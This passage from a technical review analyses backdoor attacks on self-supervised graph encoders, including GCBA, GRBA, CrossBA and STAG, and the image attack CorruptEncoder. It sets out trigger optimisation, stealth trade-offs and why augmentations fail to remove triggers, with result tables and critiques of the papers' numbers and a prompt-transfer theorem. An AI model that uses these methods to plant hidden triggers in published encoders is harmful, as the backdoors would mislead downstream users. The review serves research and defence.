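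The retraining itself seems to cause the damage, whatever the trigger looks like. With GRACE on Cora, accuracy fell by 10.3 points when an existing node was the trigger and by 9.5 points with a random trigger, slightly more than with the optimised one. Zhang and colleagues found that a smaller crafting set reduced the loss of accuracy, even though it holds fewer clean nodes in place. They explain this by the smaller changes to the weights. Even with a tenth of the default set, or about 22 nodes on Cora, the ASR stayed above 80%. An attacker could therefore accept a lower ASR to make the backdoor harder to notice.

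The trigger is far less conspicuous than in the poisoning attack. The default feature budget is 0.01, which allows 14 flipped words on Cora. With GRACE, an existing paper used as the trigger with no flipped words already achieves 79.9%, compared with 27.4% under poisoning. A poisoner has to make the node stand out because they can't directly change the weights to make the encoder respond to a fairly ordinary one.

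### Transfer between pretraining methods

A poisoner may search for a trigger with a GRACE surrogate when the developer uses CCA-SSG. Zhang and colleagues define a transfer ratio, which is the ASR with the developer's method divided by the ASR with the attacker's method. On Cora, across all six combinations of two different methods, the ratios lie between 0.95 and 1.00 for poisoning and between 0.80 and 0.92 for crafting. Across all five datasets, 23 of 30 crafting cases had a ratio above 0.8. Transfer matters less to a crafting attacker, who has the victim's encoder and can optimise the trigger on it directly.

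The poisoning ratios don't fit the main results very well. The ratio from GRACE to CCA-SSG is 1.00, so a trigger that achieves 96.2% with GRACE should achieve about 96% with CCA-SSG. But the trigger that Zhang and colleagues optimised for CCA-SSG reached only 73.3%. The ratio from CCA-SSG to GRACE is 0.95, so that trigger should achieve about 70% with GRACE, well below the 90.3% of a random trigger. Perhaps the transfer tests used a different feature budget. If the ratios are correct, a poisoner should always search for triggers with GRACE, even against a developer who uses CCA-SSG.

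### Triggers that adapt to each node

*Backdoor attacks on unsupervised graph representation learning* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GRBA, a poisoning attack that works directly on embeddings and covers more tasks than GCBA, including node clustering and graph classification. *GDetox* (Sui, Zhang and colleagues), a study of how to clean backdoored encoders, describes GRBA's triggers as adaptive, meaning that the attack fits each trigger to the node or graph that will carry it. GCBA instead attaches the same features to every victim.

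GRBA is a gradient-based, first-order attack. In this kind of attack, the attacker chooses a score to raise, such as the similarity between a triggered embedding and a target, and calculates how quickly it would change with each feature or edge of the trigger. If the rates of change for three words absent from the trigger are 0.03, −0.01 and 0.20, adding the third word should raise the score by about 0.20, so the attacker adds it and calculates again. The estimate is approximate because it treats the encoder as linear near the current trigger. The calculation requires an encoder and a score defined on embeddings, but no labels.

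Sui and colleagues retested both attacks against encoders pretrained with DGI, with triggers on 5% of the training data. They obtained these results before applying any defence:

| Dataset | GCBA: ASR | GCBA: clean accuracy | GRBA: ASR | GRBA: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 88.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% | 83.3% |
| CiteSeer | 88.3% | 72.9% | 83.4% | 74.7% |
| PubMed | 81.6% | 83.8% | 78.0% | 84.9% |
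| Flickr | 59.3% | 51.1% | 38.9% | 50.9% |

The fixed trigger beats the adaptive one on every dataset, which is not what one would expect from work on supervised backdoors, where adaptive triggers were an improvement. The comparison may not be a fair one, however. Sui and colleagues describe GCBA as an attack that converts a clean pretrained encoder with the help of some downstream data. This is the crafting version, whose attacker has much more power than someone who only poisons data. (Their Flickr graph also has 89,250 nodes, against 7,575 in the one that Zhang and colleagues used, so the two sets of Flickr results say little about each other.)

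The retest also includes three attacks designed for supervised training that nevertheless leave labels unchanged. When transferred to DGI on Cora, they had ASRs between 59.7% and 78.3%, so GRBA's 72.3% falls within their range. GRBA had higher clean accuracy, at 83.3% compared with 70.7% to 77.3% for the other three. Its ASR on Cora fell with distance from the trigger, from 72.3% at one step to 35.6% at two and 22.1% at three.

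It is less clear whether GRBA frees the attacker from knowing the target class. Feng and colleagues state that the attack can begin without knowledge of the downstream task. But Sui and colleagues describe self-supervised graph backdoors in general as attacks that put triggers into data of the target class, and they measure success against a label the attacker chose. Both descriptions could be right if calculating the triggers requires no labels but choosing which nodes get them does. In that case, GRBA needs much the same class knowledge as GCBA whenever the attacker wants a particular label.

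### Substitutes for class knowledge

This requirement is hard to remove because an attack that makes triggered papers count as security papers must include some information about where the security papers are. Without labels, the attacker can supply examples of the class, describe it, or find it by querying the finished system. Otherwise, the attacker must give up the choice of label, as the CrossBA attacker does. Recent poisoning attacks mostly change the form in which the attacker supplies the information.

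Liu and Li (2025), in *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers*, consider an attacker who poisons a graph without knowing whether the victim will train with labels, contrastively or with prompts. They first tried GTA, an earlier attack that generates a trigger for each node, on the citation network PubMed. Its triggers, made for a supervised GNN, had an ASR of 88.8% against that kind of model but only 31.5% against GRACE, which is about what random guessing would give with PubMed's three classes. Their own attack is meant to work in all three settings, but the attacker must still know the target class, because the attack builds its triggers from the surroundings of known target-class nodes and assigns the target label to poisoned nodes.

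Image attacks have also kept the requirement. The attack in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) poisons at most about 0.5% of the pretraining images and assumes no knowledge of the network or the contrastive method, but the attacker still collects a small reference set of images from the target class. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) attacks models that sort unlabelled data into clusters. This setting has no labelled task after pretraining, so an attack on it doesn't show how to obtain a chosen label in such a task.

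An attacker can also use text to specify the target class. In *Trojaning the Alignment*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) attack graph foundation models whose nodes come with text, such as the abstract of a paper. These models learn by pulling each node's graph embedding towards the embedding of its text. This weakens a trigger that changes only the graph, because the clean text keeps pulling the node's embedding back towards its correct position. When Lin, Gao and colleagues adapted CrossBA to three such models, its ASR was between 25.8% and 42.7%, and the clean accuracy of one model, GraphCLIP, fell from 67.3% to 13.8% on Cora.

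In the STAG attack, the attacker adds trigger nodes to the graph and a trigger phrase to the text of the poisoned nodes, and also supplies the text encoder, which has a learned prompt built into it. The attacker first trains this prompt and a trigger generator to map triggered text and triggered nodes to the region of the embedding space that the target class's text occupies. When the victim then trains the graph encoder in the usual way, the training ties the trigger to that region. The attacker changes no labels and doesn't see the victim's graph encoder. But controlling the text encoder is a demanding requirement, and the attacker must also name a target class and know what its text looks like.

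An attacker who can only tamper with public data would probably find it easier to learn which nodes belong to a class than to do without this knowledge. If poisoning 1% of a class is enough, the attacker has to recognise a handful of security papers and guess that some future user will want to classify papers by subject.

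## How contrastive augmentations weaken or spread a trigger

An attacker chooses the trigger and the nodes that carry it, but the developer's augmentations then delete random edges at every training step, including some that connect a trigger to its victim node. These deletions could help either the attacker or the developer. The survey *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* lists augmentations both as something an attacker can exploit and as a way to suppress a trigger.

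The hope that augmentations protect the developer comes from research on supervised training. A trigger node affects its victim only through the edge between them, so deleting that edge stops the attack. In *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a backdoored GNN with labels on a large citation network and then deleted edges one at a time. Removing an edge to a trigger changed the predictions much more than removing an ordinary edge. An encoder that often trains without the trigger edge might therefore learn the backdoor poorly.

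The opposite expectation is that deletion spreads the trigger's effect, because training then matches triggered security papers with clean ones.

### Three cases for one edge

Suppose each view deletes every edge with probability 0.3, independently of the other view. The trigger edge then survives in both views with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and in neither with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. It survives in exactly one view with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. The same calculation for other deletion probabilities gives:

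| Deletion probability in each view | Kept in both | Kept in one | Deleted in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.64 |

On Cora, GRACE uses removal probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4 for its two views, so the probability that a trigger stays in both views is 0.48, in only one 0.44, and in neither 0.08. Zhu and colleagues train for 200 steps on this graph and draw new views at each step. A poisoned node therefore has its trigger in both views for about 96 steps, in only one for about 88, and in neither for about 16.

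A developer can't remove the trigger just by deleting more edges. Even at a deletion rate of 0.8, the trigger appears in at least one view in 36% of steps, and the graph itself is damaged by then. Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy on CiteSeer was fairly stable at moderate rates, but they say in one place that the damage starts above 0.5 and in another that it starts above 0.8.

Zhang and colleagues, who designed GCBA, explain the cases through the positive pair in the InfoNCE loss. If both views lose the edge, the encoder trains on an ordinary security paper and learns nothing about the trigger. If both keep it, the trigger and the content of the target class merely occur together. If only one keeps it, the numerator of the loss becomes

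$$e^{\mathrm{sim}(f(v \oplus t),\; f(v))/\tau}$$

where $v$ is the security paper and $t$ the trigger. The definition of a backdoor asks for $f'(v \oplus t) \approx e^*$, and here $f(v)$, the embedding of a clean security paper, takes the place of $e^*$. So the developer's own loss contains the attacker's objective, at least for the poisoned nodes. The argument uses only the positive pair, and Zhang and colleagues point out that it also applies to CCA-SSG, which has no negative pairs.

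The pull is also stronger when the views disagree. If $s$ is the similarity of the positive pair and $P$ is the fraction inside the logarithm of the loss, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = -\frac{1 - P}{\tau}$$

In the earlier InfoNCE example, with $s$ = 0.9 and $\tau$ = 0.5, $P$ is 0.76 and the slope is about −0.48. If a trigger in one view lowers $s$ to 0.1, $P$ falls to 0.39 and the slope becomes about −1.22, roughly two and a half times as steep. A trigger that greatly changes the embedding therefore produces a large correction.

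### Ignoring the trigger or equating it with the class

The positive-pair argument does not establish what the correction teaches the encoder. An encoder can also make the two views agree by ignoring the trigger, which would be harmless.

Suppose security papers contain the word "encryption", systems papers contain "kernel", and the trigger node contains only a word that appears nowhere else. The encoder averages the features of a paper, one similar neighbour and, if present, the trigger. It then maps "encryption" to (1, 0) and "kernel" to (0, 1). One version of the encoder maps the trigger word to (0, 0), so the word adds nothing to the output. Another maps it to (4, 0), in the same direction as "encryption".

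| | Ignores the odd word | Equates it with "encryption" |
|---|---|---|
| Security paper without trigger | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Security paper with trigger | (0.67, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Cosine similarity of these two | 1 | 1 |
| Systems paper with trigger | (0, 0.67) | (1.33, 0.67) |
| Its similarity to a security paper | 0 | 0.89 |

Both encoders match the security paper's two views perfectly, so the loss on this pair is the same for both. Only the encoder that treats the words as equivalent has a backdoor, but the pretraining data contains no triggered systems paper that would expose the difference.

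Feature masking may favour the backdoor. GRACE masks a word for all nodes of a view at once, so a view that loses "encryption" can't recover it from the neighbours. The encoder then has only the trigger left to recognise a security paper by. Because the attacker attached triggers only to security papers, the trigger is useful evidence about the other view and helps the encoder put the paper in the right region of the embedding space.

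A full-budget poisoning trigger on Cora also survives masking easily. Of its roughly 430 added words, about 301 remain when GRACE masks 30% of the features and 258 when it masks 40%. An ordinary paper with 18 words keeps about 13 or 11 at the same rates. This explanation is only a guess about GCBA, since Zhang and colleagues did not test masking separately, but something similar seems to happen with images. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* cites earlier work in which poisoning entangled backdoor features with those of the target class, which made defence harder.

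### What happens when the trigger edge is controlled

Zhang and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the augmentations so that they always treated the trigger edge the same way. The experiment appears to use GRACE on Cora, since the ASR under ordinary training matches that in their main test of that combination.

| Trigger edge during pretraining | ASR | Flipping rate |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger in the graph | 7.4% | 0.0% |
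| Never deleted | 100% | 100% |
| Always kept in one view and deleted in the other | 81.2% | 78.0% |
| Deleted at random, as usual | 96.2% | 95.7% |

The drop in clean accuracy was 0.2 or 0.3 points in every row, including the one without triggers, so it is probably noise.

Random deletion lowers the attack success rate by less than four points compared with an edge that always survives, so augmentations don't remove the trigger, at least at these deletion rates. The encoder can also learn the backdoor through deletion. In the 81.2% row, it never sees the trigger in both views of a paper at once, yet it evidently doesn't just learn to ignore the trigger.

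The 100% ASR from co-occurrence is harder to reconcile with the original explanation. Zhang and colleagues call the one-view case the most important and expect mere co-occurrence to create only a weak connection. They reply that the one-view case is still critical because random augmentation produces a mixture that the attacker can't control. This explains why the attacker can't avoid the one-view case, but the attack doesn't need it to succeed.

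GRBA's results with DGI, which doesn't rely on deleting edges to make two views, support this reading. Sui and colleagues still measured an ASR of 72.3% on Cora. The mixture also doesn't behave like a simple average, since weighting the three controlled results by GRACE's probabilities for Cora gives an ASR of about 84%, well below the 96.2% from ordinary training. Perhaps it is enough for the trigger to appear in both views often enough during training, and the other steps do little harm.

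The flipping rate of exactly zero in the row without triggers is ambiguous. The trigger may do nothing to an encoder that never trained on it, or Zhang and colleagues may have left the trigger out of the test inputs as well. Other triggers can affect a clean model. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained a GNN with labels on a version of Cora with all triggers removed, one attack still reached an ASR of 34.7%, compared with 14.3% for random guessing.

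The controlled experiment also covers only one dataset and one pretraining method, and it doesn't vary the deletion rate. The rate does vary somewhat in the main GCBA results, though not by design, because Zhang and colleagues kept each pretraining method's default settings. For CiteSeer, GRACE deletes edges with probability 0.2 in one view and none in the other, so the one-view case occurs in 20% of steps instead of 44%. The ASR was 94.6%, close to the 96.2% on Cora. The two graphs differ in many other ways, but these results show no sign that the attack depends on frequent deletion.

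GCA should usually treat an edge to a new node with no other connections as unimportant, so it probably deletes trigger edges more often than GRACE would at the same average deletion rate. The poisoning attack still had an ASR of 100% on all three citation networks.

Turning edge deletion off would leave every trigger edge in both views, the arrangement that gave the attacker a 100% success rate. A developer might still consider it because accuracy falls only slightly. When Zhu and colleagues turned it off, GRACE's accuracy fell from 72.1% to 72.0% on CiteSeer and from 84.2% to 83.6% on DBLP.

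### Random cropping in image pretraining

Contrastive methods for images usually create two views by cropping the same picture twice. CorruptEncoder, an image attack by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, exploits this by cutting an object of the target class, such as a dog, out of a reference photograph and pasting it onto an unrelated background next to a small trigger patch. If one crop contains part of the dog and the other contains the patch, training pulls the two crops' embeddings together.

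The layout determines how often this happens. For a square crop of side $s$, let $p_1(s)$ be the probability that one crop lies entirely inside the object, and $p_2(s)$ the probability that the other contains the whole trigger and none of the object. The attacker maximises

$$p = \frac{1}{S} \int_0^S p_1(s)\, p_2(s)\, ds$$

where $S$ is the shorter side of the background. The analysis by Zhang, Liu and colleagues puts the object at an edge or corner and the trigger in the middle of the remaining space. With the object beside the trigger, the background should be as tall as the object and about twice as wide.

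For example, suppose a 200 × 200 object fills the left half of a 400 × 200 picture, and a 40 × 40 trigger sits in the middle of the right half. A crop of side 100 can start at 300 horizontal and 100 vertical positions, treating positions as continuous. The crop falls entirely inside the object in one third of these positions. It contains the trigger and avoids the object in 60 × 60 of the 300 × 100 positions, or 12%. In a pair of crops, the first falls inside the object and the second contains the trigger while avoiding the object 4% of the time, or 8% if either crop may be the one with the trigger. The graph attacker gets a one-view case in over 40% of steps without designing anything.

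Both views of a graph also contain the victim, so the encoder could match them while ignoring the trigger. In CorruptEncoder's favourable pairs, by contrast, one crop shows only the dog and the other shows the patch without the dog, so the crops share little that the encoder could match except some background.

This may be why co-occurrence alone works much worse for images. In a comparison by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, SSL-Backdoor, which stamps the patch on ordinary photographs of the target class, had an ASR of 14.3% with 650 reference images, while CorruptEncoder reached 89.9% with only three. Both attacks poisoned 0.5% of the pretraining images, and the classifier had 100 classes. In GCBA, by contrast, the trigger's many words enter the victim's average whenever the edge survives, which may be enough to make co-occurrence effective.

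Zhang, Liu and colleagues also propose a defence called localized cropping. It takes the first crop as usual, enlarges that crop's region by a fraction $\delta$, and takes the second crop from inside the enlarged region. The two crops then tend to show the same things, so the dog and the patch rarely end up in different views.

| Cropping during pretraining | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random cropping | 61.2% | 89.9% |
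| Localized, $\delta$ = 0.5 | 61.0% | 84.1% |
| Localized, $\delta$ = 0.3 | 58.5% | 17.1% |
| Localized, $\delta$ = 0.2 | 56.3% | 0.9% |
| Localized, $\delta$ = 0.1 | 55.7% | 0.8% |
| No random cropping | 31.1% | 2.0% |

At $\delta$ = 0.2 the defence stops the attack but lowers accuracy by about five points. It lowers the accuracy of a clean encoder by nearly as much, from 60.8% to 56.2%. No setting in the table combines high accuracy with a low ASR, though $\delta$ = 0.3 might be acceptable to someone who considers an attack unlikely.

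These results confirm that the backdoor depends on the difference between the crops. Removing the other augmentations, such as blurring, while keeping random cropping left the attack success rate (ASR) at 69.3%, even though accuracy fell to 44.7%. ContrastiveCrop, a more sophisticated method that finds the meaningful part of a picture and crops there, did not help either. That part included both the object and the trigger, and the ASR was 90.8%.

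The obvious equivalent for graphs would be to delete the same edges in both views. Like localized cropping, this would prevent the trigger from appearing in only one view. It probably wouldn't stop GCBA, however, because the trigger could still appear in both views, and on Cora a trigger that always did so gave an ASR of 100%.

### Removing more of the graph

The developer can also remove whole nodes. Zhang and colleagues adapted random subsampling, a defence that trains the encoder on many random subgraphs. With a subsampling ratio $\mu$ of 0.6, each subgraph loses 40% of the nodes, and the remaining nodes lose 40% of their features. The defence only helps against poisoning, because an attacker who alters a published encoder does so after the developer has finished training it.

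As $\mu$ decreased from 1.0 to 0.2, the ASR of GCBA poisoning first fell and then rose. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to the loss of trigger nodes. They argue that the ASR rose because, past some point, subsampling damages the ordinary content of the graph so much that even a few triggers have a large effect.

Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. A victim and its trigger both survive in a fraction $\mu^2$ of the subgraphs, which is 36% at a ratio of 0.6 and only 4% at 0.2. But at 0.2, an ordinary Cora paper with 18 words keeps about four of them, while a trigger with 430 added words keeps about 86, so the few triggers that remain are far easier to recognise than anything else in the graph. Poisoning 1% of the target class was nearly as effective as poisoning 10%, so a shortage of triggers may not weaken the attack much.

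It is hard to judge from this experiment whether any ratio would be useful in practice, because Zhang and colleagues plot the ASR but not the clean accuracy and don't name the dataset. *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (2025), a study of how to clean backdoored GNNs, accepts that random sampling dilutes the backdoor but warns that it may also discard vital features.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested randomized smoothing, a related defence that also relies on random deletion, against three supervised attacks. On Cora, it reduced the ASR from 97.7–99.0% to 51.3–54.2%, but accuracy fell from about 83% to 70–73%. On PubMed, accuracy hardly changed, but the ASR was still 42–49%. These remaining success rates would still be a serious problem for the lender in the earlier example.

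Zhang, Lin and colleagues had much more success using edge deletion to find poisoned nodes. Their method, RIGBD, repeatedly deletes random edges from a labelled graph and finds nodes whose predictions change sharply. It then trains a new classifier to assign a lower probability to the target class on those nodes. This brought the ASR of all three attacks close to zero.

The method may not transfer well to contrastive pretraining. In GCBA, the poisoned nodes are real members of the target class, and training teaches the encoder to embed them similarly with and without the trigger. Deleting the trigger edge should therefore change their embeddings little, so these nodes would not stand out. Deleting it from a triggered systems paper should still change that paper's embedding a lot, but the developer has no such paper to examine.

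Liu and Li more recently tested their attack on encoders pretrained with GRACE and CCA-SSG, along with supervised and prompted models. The RIGBD defense reduced the attack's average ASR on Cora only from 96% to 89%, while it reduced that of UGBA, an older attack made for supervised training, from 63% to 21%. The contrastive encoders' results can't be separated from these averages. Liu and Li also gave the poisoned nodes false labels and did not vary the augmentations, so the GCBA experiment is still more direct evidence of how edge deletion affects a trigger.

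## Encoder backdoors for tasks the attacker has not seen

Someone who publishes an encoder for general use rarely knows who will download it, or what task, labels and prompt method they will use. The crafting version of GCBA doesn't fit this case because it needs a few example nodes from the attacker's target class. CrossBA, which Lyu and colleagues designed for graph prompt learning, needs no such examples. Its attacker runs all of pretraining but never sees the user's graph, labels or prompt.

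### The trigger as its own target

CrossBA uses the trigger's own embedding as the target embedding. The trigger has three nodes, all linked to one another. In each pretraining graph, the attacker connects the trigger by a single edge to a randomly chosen node, called the anchor.

Let $G$ be a pretraining graph, $t$ the trigger, $f$ a clean encoder and $f'$ the backdoored one. The attacker minimises the sum

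$$L_{\text{bkd}} + L_{\text{con}} + \alpha L_{\text{keep}} + \beta L_{\text{feat}}$$

over the weights of $f'$ and the features of the trigger nodes. The backdoor loss is

$$L_{\text{bkd}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_G\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f'(G \oplus t),\, f'(t)\big) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_G\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f'(G \oplus t),\, f'(G)\big)$$

It pulls every triggered graph towards the embedding of the bare trigger, and pushes it away from the embedding of the same graph without the trigger. The other three terms hide the attack:

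| Term | Effect | Usual weight |
|---|---|---|
| $L_{\text{con}}$ | Trains the encoder on clean graphs with an ordinary contrastive loss | 1 |
| $L_{\text{keep}}$ | Keeps the embeddings of clean graphs close to those of the clean encoder | $\alpha$ = 0.5 |
| $L_{\text{feat}}$ | Makes the features of the trigger nodes resemble those of the anchor | $\beta$ = 0.05 |

The push is much weaker than the pull because $\lambda$ is usually 0.05. Suppose a triggered graph starts with a similarity of 0.4 to the trigger and 0.9 to its clean version, and training changes these to 0.98 and 0.1. The backdoor loss falls from −0.355 to −0.975, with 0.58 of the drop coming from the pull and 0.04 from the push.

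The attacker could instead optimise the target embedding directly as a free vector. Lyu and colleagues advise against this because the vector might take extreme values that no real graph produces, which would make triggered inputs easy to detect. The trigger's own embedding is always one that the encoder can produce. It is probably also easy to reach, since every triggered graph contains the trigger and its embedding already partly reflects the trigger.

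The attacker improves the trigger and the encoder in turn:

1. Train a clean encoder $f$ on the pretraining graphs and make a copy, $f'$.
2. Attach the trigger to an anchor in each graph.
3. Hold $f'$ fixed and adjust the features of the trigger nodes to reduce $L_{\text{bkd}} + \beta L_{\text{feat}}$.
4. Hold the new trigger fixed and adjust the weights of $f'$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds.

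The formula for step 4 includes the pull towards the trigger and $L_{\text{keep}}$ from the full objective, but omits the push and the contrastive loss. The example commands in the official code release, xtLyu's *CrossBA*, are consistent with this reading because they label the two weights of 0.05 as trigger parameters and the weight of 0.5 as a GNN parameter.

If the formula is complete, step 4 is almost the same as GCBA crafting, except that it uses the trigger's embedding in place of the target-class nodes. Controlling pretraining would then be convenient for the attacker but probably not necessary, since they could download someone else's clean encoder and start from step 2 with some unlabelled graphs of their own.

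### Five kinds of mismatch

Lyu and colleagues tested the attack with five ways in which the user's task can differ from pretraining. In order of roughly increasing difference, they are:

- Cross-distribution: the data have the same source, features and classes, but a different distribution.
- Cross-class: the data have the same source, but the user's classes did not appear in pretraining.
- Cross-dataset: the datasets differ but belong to the same field, such as Cora and CiteSeer.
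- Cross-domain: the fields differ. The attacker pretrains on Photo, a network of products that Amazon customers buy together, and the user classifies papers.
- Cross-task: the kind of task differs. The attacker pretrains on ENZYMES, a set of 600 enzymes for graph classification, and the user classifies the nodes of a citation network.

The fifth dataset was Computers, another Amazon network. The encoders were a graph attention network and a graph transformer. The prompt methods were GraphPrompt, All-in-One, and a version of All-in-One with meta-learning, which trains the prompt on many small tasks so that it adapts quickly. Lyu and colleagues pretrained the encoders with link prediction for GraphPrompt and with GraphCL for the other two methods.

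This gives 132 tests of CrossBA. The accuracy changes below are in percentage points, relative to a clean encoder.

| Mismatch | Tests | Lowest ASR | Largest accuracy loss | Largest accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-distribution | 36 | 90% | 4 | 16 |
| Cross-class | 36 | 94% | 5 | 16 |
| Cross-dataset | 24 | 93% | 6 | 25 |
| Cross-domain | 24 | 99% | 4 | 15 |
| Cross-task | 12 | 87% | 1 | 26 |

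In 113 of the tests, the attack success rate rounds to 100%. A larger mismatch doesn't consistently weaken the attack, which is strongest in the cross-domain tests. This makes sense if the encoder has learned to respond to the trigger almost regardless of the surrounding data, since the attacker uses the same trigger in every task.

With meta-learning and the graph attention network, cross-task accuracy on CiteSeer was 64% for the clean encoder and 90% for the backdoored one. Nothing in the attack should raise accuracy by 26 points, so the clean encoder was probably badly trained. A poor clean encoder can hide a real loss of accuracy, so the reported maximum loss of 6 points is not very informative. The tables also don't include variation between runs.

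In the meta-learning tests, which make up a third of the results, several competing attacks have an accuracy of exactly 50% on different datasets. This suggests that the tasks had two balanced classes and the classifier gave every input the same answer. If so, a trigger that did nothing would already have an ASR of about 50%. CrossBA's ASR is well above that, but these tests are easier than those with six or seven classes.

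The set-up also gives the attacker an advantage that might not exist in real use. Datasets have different numbers of features, so Lyu and colleagues compress each node's features to 100 numbers with singular value decomposition, a standard method for summarising a large table. The attacker can then adjust a trigger node's 100 numbers freely. On Cora, however, a real attacker would have to publish a paper whose words become roughly the right numbers after the user compresses them. The attacker can't calculate those numbers in advance, because the compression depends on the user's data.

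### The comparison with GCBA

Lyu and colleagues also tested an adaptation of GCBA that needs no examples of the target class. The attacker clusters the clean embeddings of the pretraining data and uses the centre of one cluster as the target embedding. In one version the attacker picks the cluster at random, and in the other the attacker picks the most isolated cluster. In both, the attacker then retrains the encoder as in GCBA crafting.

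The adapted attacks do badly. The table gives clean accuracy followed by ASR for three of the tests, all with the graph attention network.

| Test | Clean encoder | GCBA, random cluster | GCBA, isolated cluster | CrossBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-in-One, CiteSeer, cross-distribution | 84% / – | 24% / 51% | 24% / 62% | 83% / 90% |
| GraphPrompt, CiteSeer, cross-distribution | 76% / – | 69% / 5% | 78% / 1% | 80% / 100% |
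| All-in-One, Cora, cross-class | 78% / – | 47% / 100% | 49% / 100% | 78% / 100% |

A 60-point loss in accuracy is suspicious. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests of GCBA crafting, which included a graph attention network, the largest loss was 10.4 points.

The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, may explain much of the difference. Lyu and colleagues retrained the encoder at a rate of 0.001 for GCBA but 0.0001 for CrossBA. They cite the GCBA paper for the higher rate, but that paper uses it to train the user's classifier, not to retrain the encoder. A rate ten times as high could easily make the encoder worse at handling clean graphs, and CrossBA might have done the same damage at that rate.

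Luo and colleagues later repeated the comparison on three graph foundation models, GCOPE, SAMGPT and MDGPT, with five labelled nodes per class. They tested on Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed, Photo and Computers, each time pretraining on the other datasets. Their own attack, GFM-BA, doesn't change the encoder's weights, so its clean accuracy is that of a clean encoder. The ASRs here count any fixed class as a success.

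| Model | ASR of adapted GCBA | ASR of CrossBA | Accuracy loss from CrossBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCOPE | 27–65% | 74–100% | 0.2–4.4 points |
| SAMGPT | 52–95% | 92–100% | 0.2–2.7 points |
| MDGPT | Not tested | 82–100% | 11.0–22.8 points |

The adapted GCBA attacks lost less than 10 points of accuracy in 17 of 20 tests, and never more than 18. The collapse that Lyu and colleagues saw is therefore not typical of the method. CrossBA still had the higher ASR on every dataset, so its advantage in ASR seems real. Luo and colleagues were promoting a competing attack, but they had no obvious reason to favour either of these baselines.

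The MDGPT results undermine the claim that CrossBA hardly affects accuracy. On CiteSeer, the backdoored encoder reached 37.8% accuracy, compared with 60.6% for the clean one. The cause is unclear. MDGPT pretrains with link prediction instead of a contrastive loss, but so did the GraphPrompt encoders of Lyu and colleagues, which showed no similar drop. An attacker who hopes to go unnoticed would therefore have to check each model's accuracy before publishing it.

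### A theorem about prompts

Lyu and colleagues also argue that prompting helps the backdoor transfer. A prompt is useful because it makes the user's graphs resemble the pretraining graphs in the encoder's embedding space. If it also makes the user's triggered graphs resemble triggered pretraining graphs, the backdoor should work better on the new task.

The argument rests on an upper bound. Let $G_s$ be a graph from pretraining, $G_u$ a graph from the user's task, and $t^+$ a copy of the trigger with some links randomly added or removed. Writing $\otimes P$ for the addition of a prompt graph $P$, the bound is

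$$L_{\text{bkd}}^{\text{user}} \le L_{\text{con}}^{\text{pre}} + 2\sqrt{d(t^+,\, G_s \oplus t)} + 2\sqrt{d\big(G_s \oplus t,\, (G_u \oplus t) \otimes P\big)} + C$$

where

$$d(A, B) = 2\sqrt{k}\,(k-1)\,\ell\mu - \bar{s}(A, B)$$

Here $\bar{s}(A,B)$ is the average similarity between the embeddings of two sets of graphs, $k$ is the number of nodes in a graph, $\ell$ is the encoder's Lipschitz constant, $\mu$ is an upper bound on the size of the node features, and $C$ is an unspecified constant.

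The backdoor loss on the user's task is at most the sum of the contrastive loss in pretraining, two gaps, and a constant. The first gap shrinks when triggered pretraining graphs resemble the trigger. The second shrinks when the user's triggered and prompted graphs resemble the triggered pretraining graphs. The prompt appears only in the second gap.

The bound comes from research on domain adaptation, where a classifier trained on one kind of data has to work on another, such as product photographs and webcam pictures. Long, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*, give the inequality

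$$\epsilon_{\text{new}} \le \epsilon_{\text{old}} + 2\,d_k + C$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{old}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{new}}$ are the error rates on the two kinds of data and $d_k$ is the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions. Its square adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets.

To use this inequality, Lyu and colleagues rewrite both of their losses as the loss of a single classifier, which judges how close a graph's embedding is to the trigger's. In the proof, $L_{\text{con}}^{\text{pre}}$ then measures how well the encoder matches altered copies of the trigger to the trigger, rather than how well it matches altered copies of real graphs, as in ordinary pretraining. The trigger isn't one of those real graphs, so an encoder can have a low pretraining loss without making the term in the proof small.

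The distance in the proof also lacks the factor of two on the similarity between the sets. Suppose two identical sets have an average similarity of 0.8, both within and between them. The correct squared distance is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1.6 = 0, but the proof's formula gives 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.8. If similarities are never negative, the omission loosens the bound without making it false.

The next step loosens the bound much more. Lyu and colleagues replace the similarity within each set with a worst-case limit, $\sqrt{k}\,(k-1)\,\ell\mu$. For a graph of ten nodes with $\ell = \mu = 1$, the two limits add up to 56.9, but the classifier in the proof uses a similarity that ranges only from 0 to 1. The gap between the user's triggered graphs and the triggered pretraining graphs therefore contributes $2\sqrt{56.9} \approx 15.1$ to the bound if they have no similarity, and $2\sqrt{55.9} \approx 15.0$ if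 their similarity is perfect. Even the best possible prompt would improve the bound by less than 1%.

The classifier's loss always lies between −1 and 0, so a bound of around 15 excludes no possible value. Tighter limits would not fully solve this, because the constant $C$ in the proof sketch by Long and colleagues absorbs a 2, which is already more than the largest possible difference between two such losses. A more careful derivation might remove the 2. But lowering even a tight bound on a loss doesn't necessarily lower the loss.

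### Alignment of clean and triggered graphs

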